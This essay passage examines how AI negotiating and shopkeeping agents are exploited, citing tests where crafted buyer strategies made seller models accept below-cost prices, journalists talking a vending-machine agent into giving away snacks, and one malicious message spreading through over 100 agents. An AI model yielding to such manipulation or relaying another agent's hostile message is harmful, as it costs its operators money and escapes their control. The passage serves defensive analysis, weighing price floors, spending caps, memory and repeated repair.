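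In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft tested many strategies without selecting the best one. In their simulated market, a seller has ten coffee beans worth $4 each to it, and a buyer with $30 values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 benefits both. When GPT-5 played both sides without special instructions, all 1,000 negotiations ended in that range. The researchers then gave the buyer strategies from an automatically generated pool of about 30,000. As the seller, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted less than $4 a bean in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%.

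At a rate of 0.5%, GPT-5 would make about 50 losing sales in 10,000 negotiations. Each could cost at most $40, the value of all ten beans, or $2,000 in total. If the other negotiations each earned $10, for example by selling five beans at $6, the seller would still be nearly $100,000 ahead. But the 0.5% rate is an average over thousands of strategies, and a real exploiter would keep using whichever one worked. That difference probably explains much of the contrast with the bargaining game, where the search picked out the strongest opponent and even GPT-5.2 made losing deals in most games.

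The same thing has happened in an actual shop. Huang and colleagues recount a case, documented by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which journalists persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss. The machine can lose no more than its contents between refills, but the total possible loss grows with the number of refills.

A simple check outside the model could prevent many such losses. If a program had blocked every sale below $4 a bean, no coffee seller would have lost money, whatever the buyer said. A floor of 30 units in the bargaining game would have kept every target's result from falling below zero. But the opponent could still take almost the whole surplus of 40, leaving the target about 20 units short of an even split in each game, and the total shortfall would grow in proportion to the number of games. A floor also works only if the owner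 knows what the goods cost, which is easy to work out for snacks but harder for advice or custom software.

### Copies, memory and repairs

An opponent who has taken 25 units from an AI agent can try the same approach again, unless the agent's operator has kept a record for it. But adding a memory doesn't always help. In their second set-up, Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a notebook and showed them its contents at every step. None of the models did better on long tasks as a result, and some did worse. In an earlier trial, writing and rereading notes seemed to use up steps that the strongest models needed for the work. These notes covered a single run and contained whatever the model selected. The rules that protected the bargaining agents were also a kind of memory, but they were a short list drawn from the games in which the agents had lost the most.

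Starting a new session without memory keeps an agent's earlier mistakes from carrying over. The puzzle-solving agents that stuck to their first guess might have done better if a new session had tried the problem without seeing that guess. But it also leaves the agent open to an opponent who comes back. A long session with a full record protects better against such an opponent but lets early errors persist. An operator can get some of both benefits by starting new sessions with a short list of past losses and no other history.

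Long sessions can go wrong in ways that resemble fatigue, even though agents don't get tired from one session to the next. Khanal and colleagues looked for points at which an agent's choice of tools suddenly became disorganised. They found such points in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models and less often in runs by weaker models. They think the strongest models have higher rates because these models attempt more ambitious plans.

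The number of copies may matter more than memory. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and each makes 1,000 decisions a day, a defect that costs 2 cents per decision costs the company $20,000 a day. A person with the same defect who made 100 decisions a day would take about 27 years to lose that much. An exploiter who finds a weakness in one copy can use it on the others without searching again. Agents that talk to one another can also spread a problem. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which one malicious message passed through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes.

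Running many copies of an agent also reveals a small defect much sooner. The forecaster described earlier, who overpaid by 0.2 cents on each $1 ticket, needed 250,000 tickets before the loss could be distinguished from bad luck, which would take 68 years at ten tickets a day. A thousand copies, each buying ten a day, would reach that number in 25 days. Together they would still lose about $500, because detection takes the same number of tickets. The owner could then correct all the copies at once.

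This works only if someone combines the records. If the 1,000 copies belonged to 1,000 customers who each checked only their own account, each would see a loss of about 50 cents after 25 days and have no reason to suspect anything. The company that supplies the model might see the pattern if the customers share their records with it.

Spending limits cap losses even if nobody finds the defect, but the size of the cap depends on what the limit covers. A limit of $5 per session still allows a loss of $50,000 over 10,000 sessions. A limit of $1,000 a month for all sessions together allows at most $12,000 a year. The possible loss still grows with time, but at a rate set by the owner.

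Repairs stop a loss only until an opponent finds another weakness. Suppose an opponent takes a week to find each new weakness, which costs the owner $1,000 a day for the two days needed to notice and repair it. The owner loses $2,000 every nine days, or about $81,000 a year. If each repair made the next search take twice as long, the opponent could complete only five searches in the first year, and the owner would lose $10,000. Wang and colleagues found that a minority of their repaired agents needed further rounds of repair, and they propose alternating searches and repairs to measure whether agents become harder to exploit over time.
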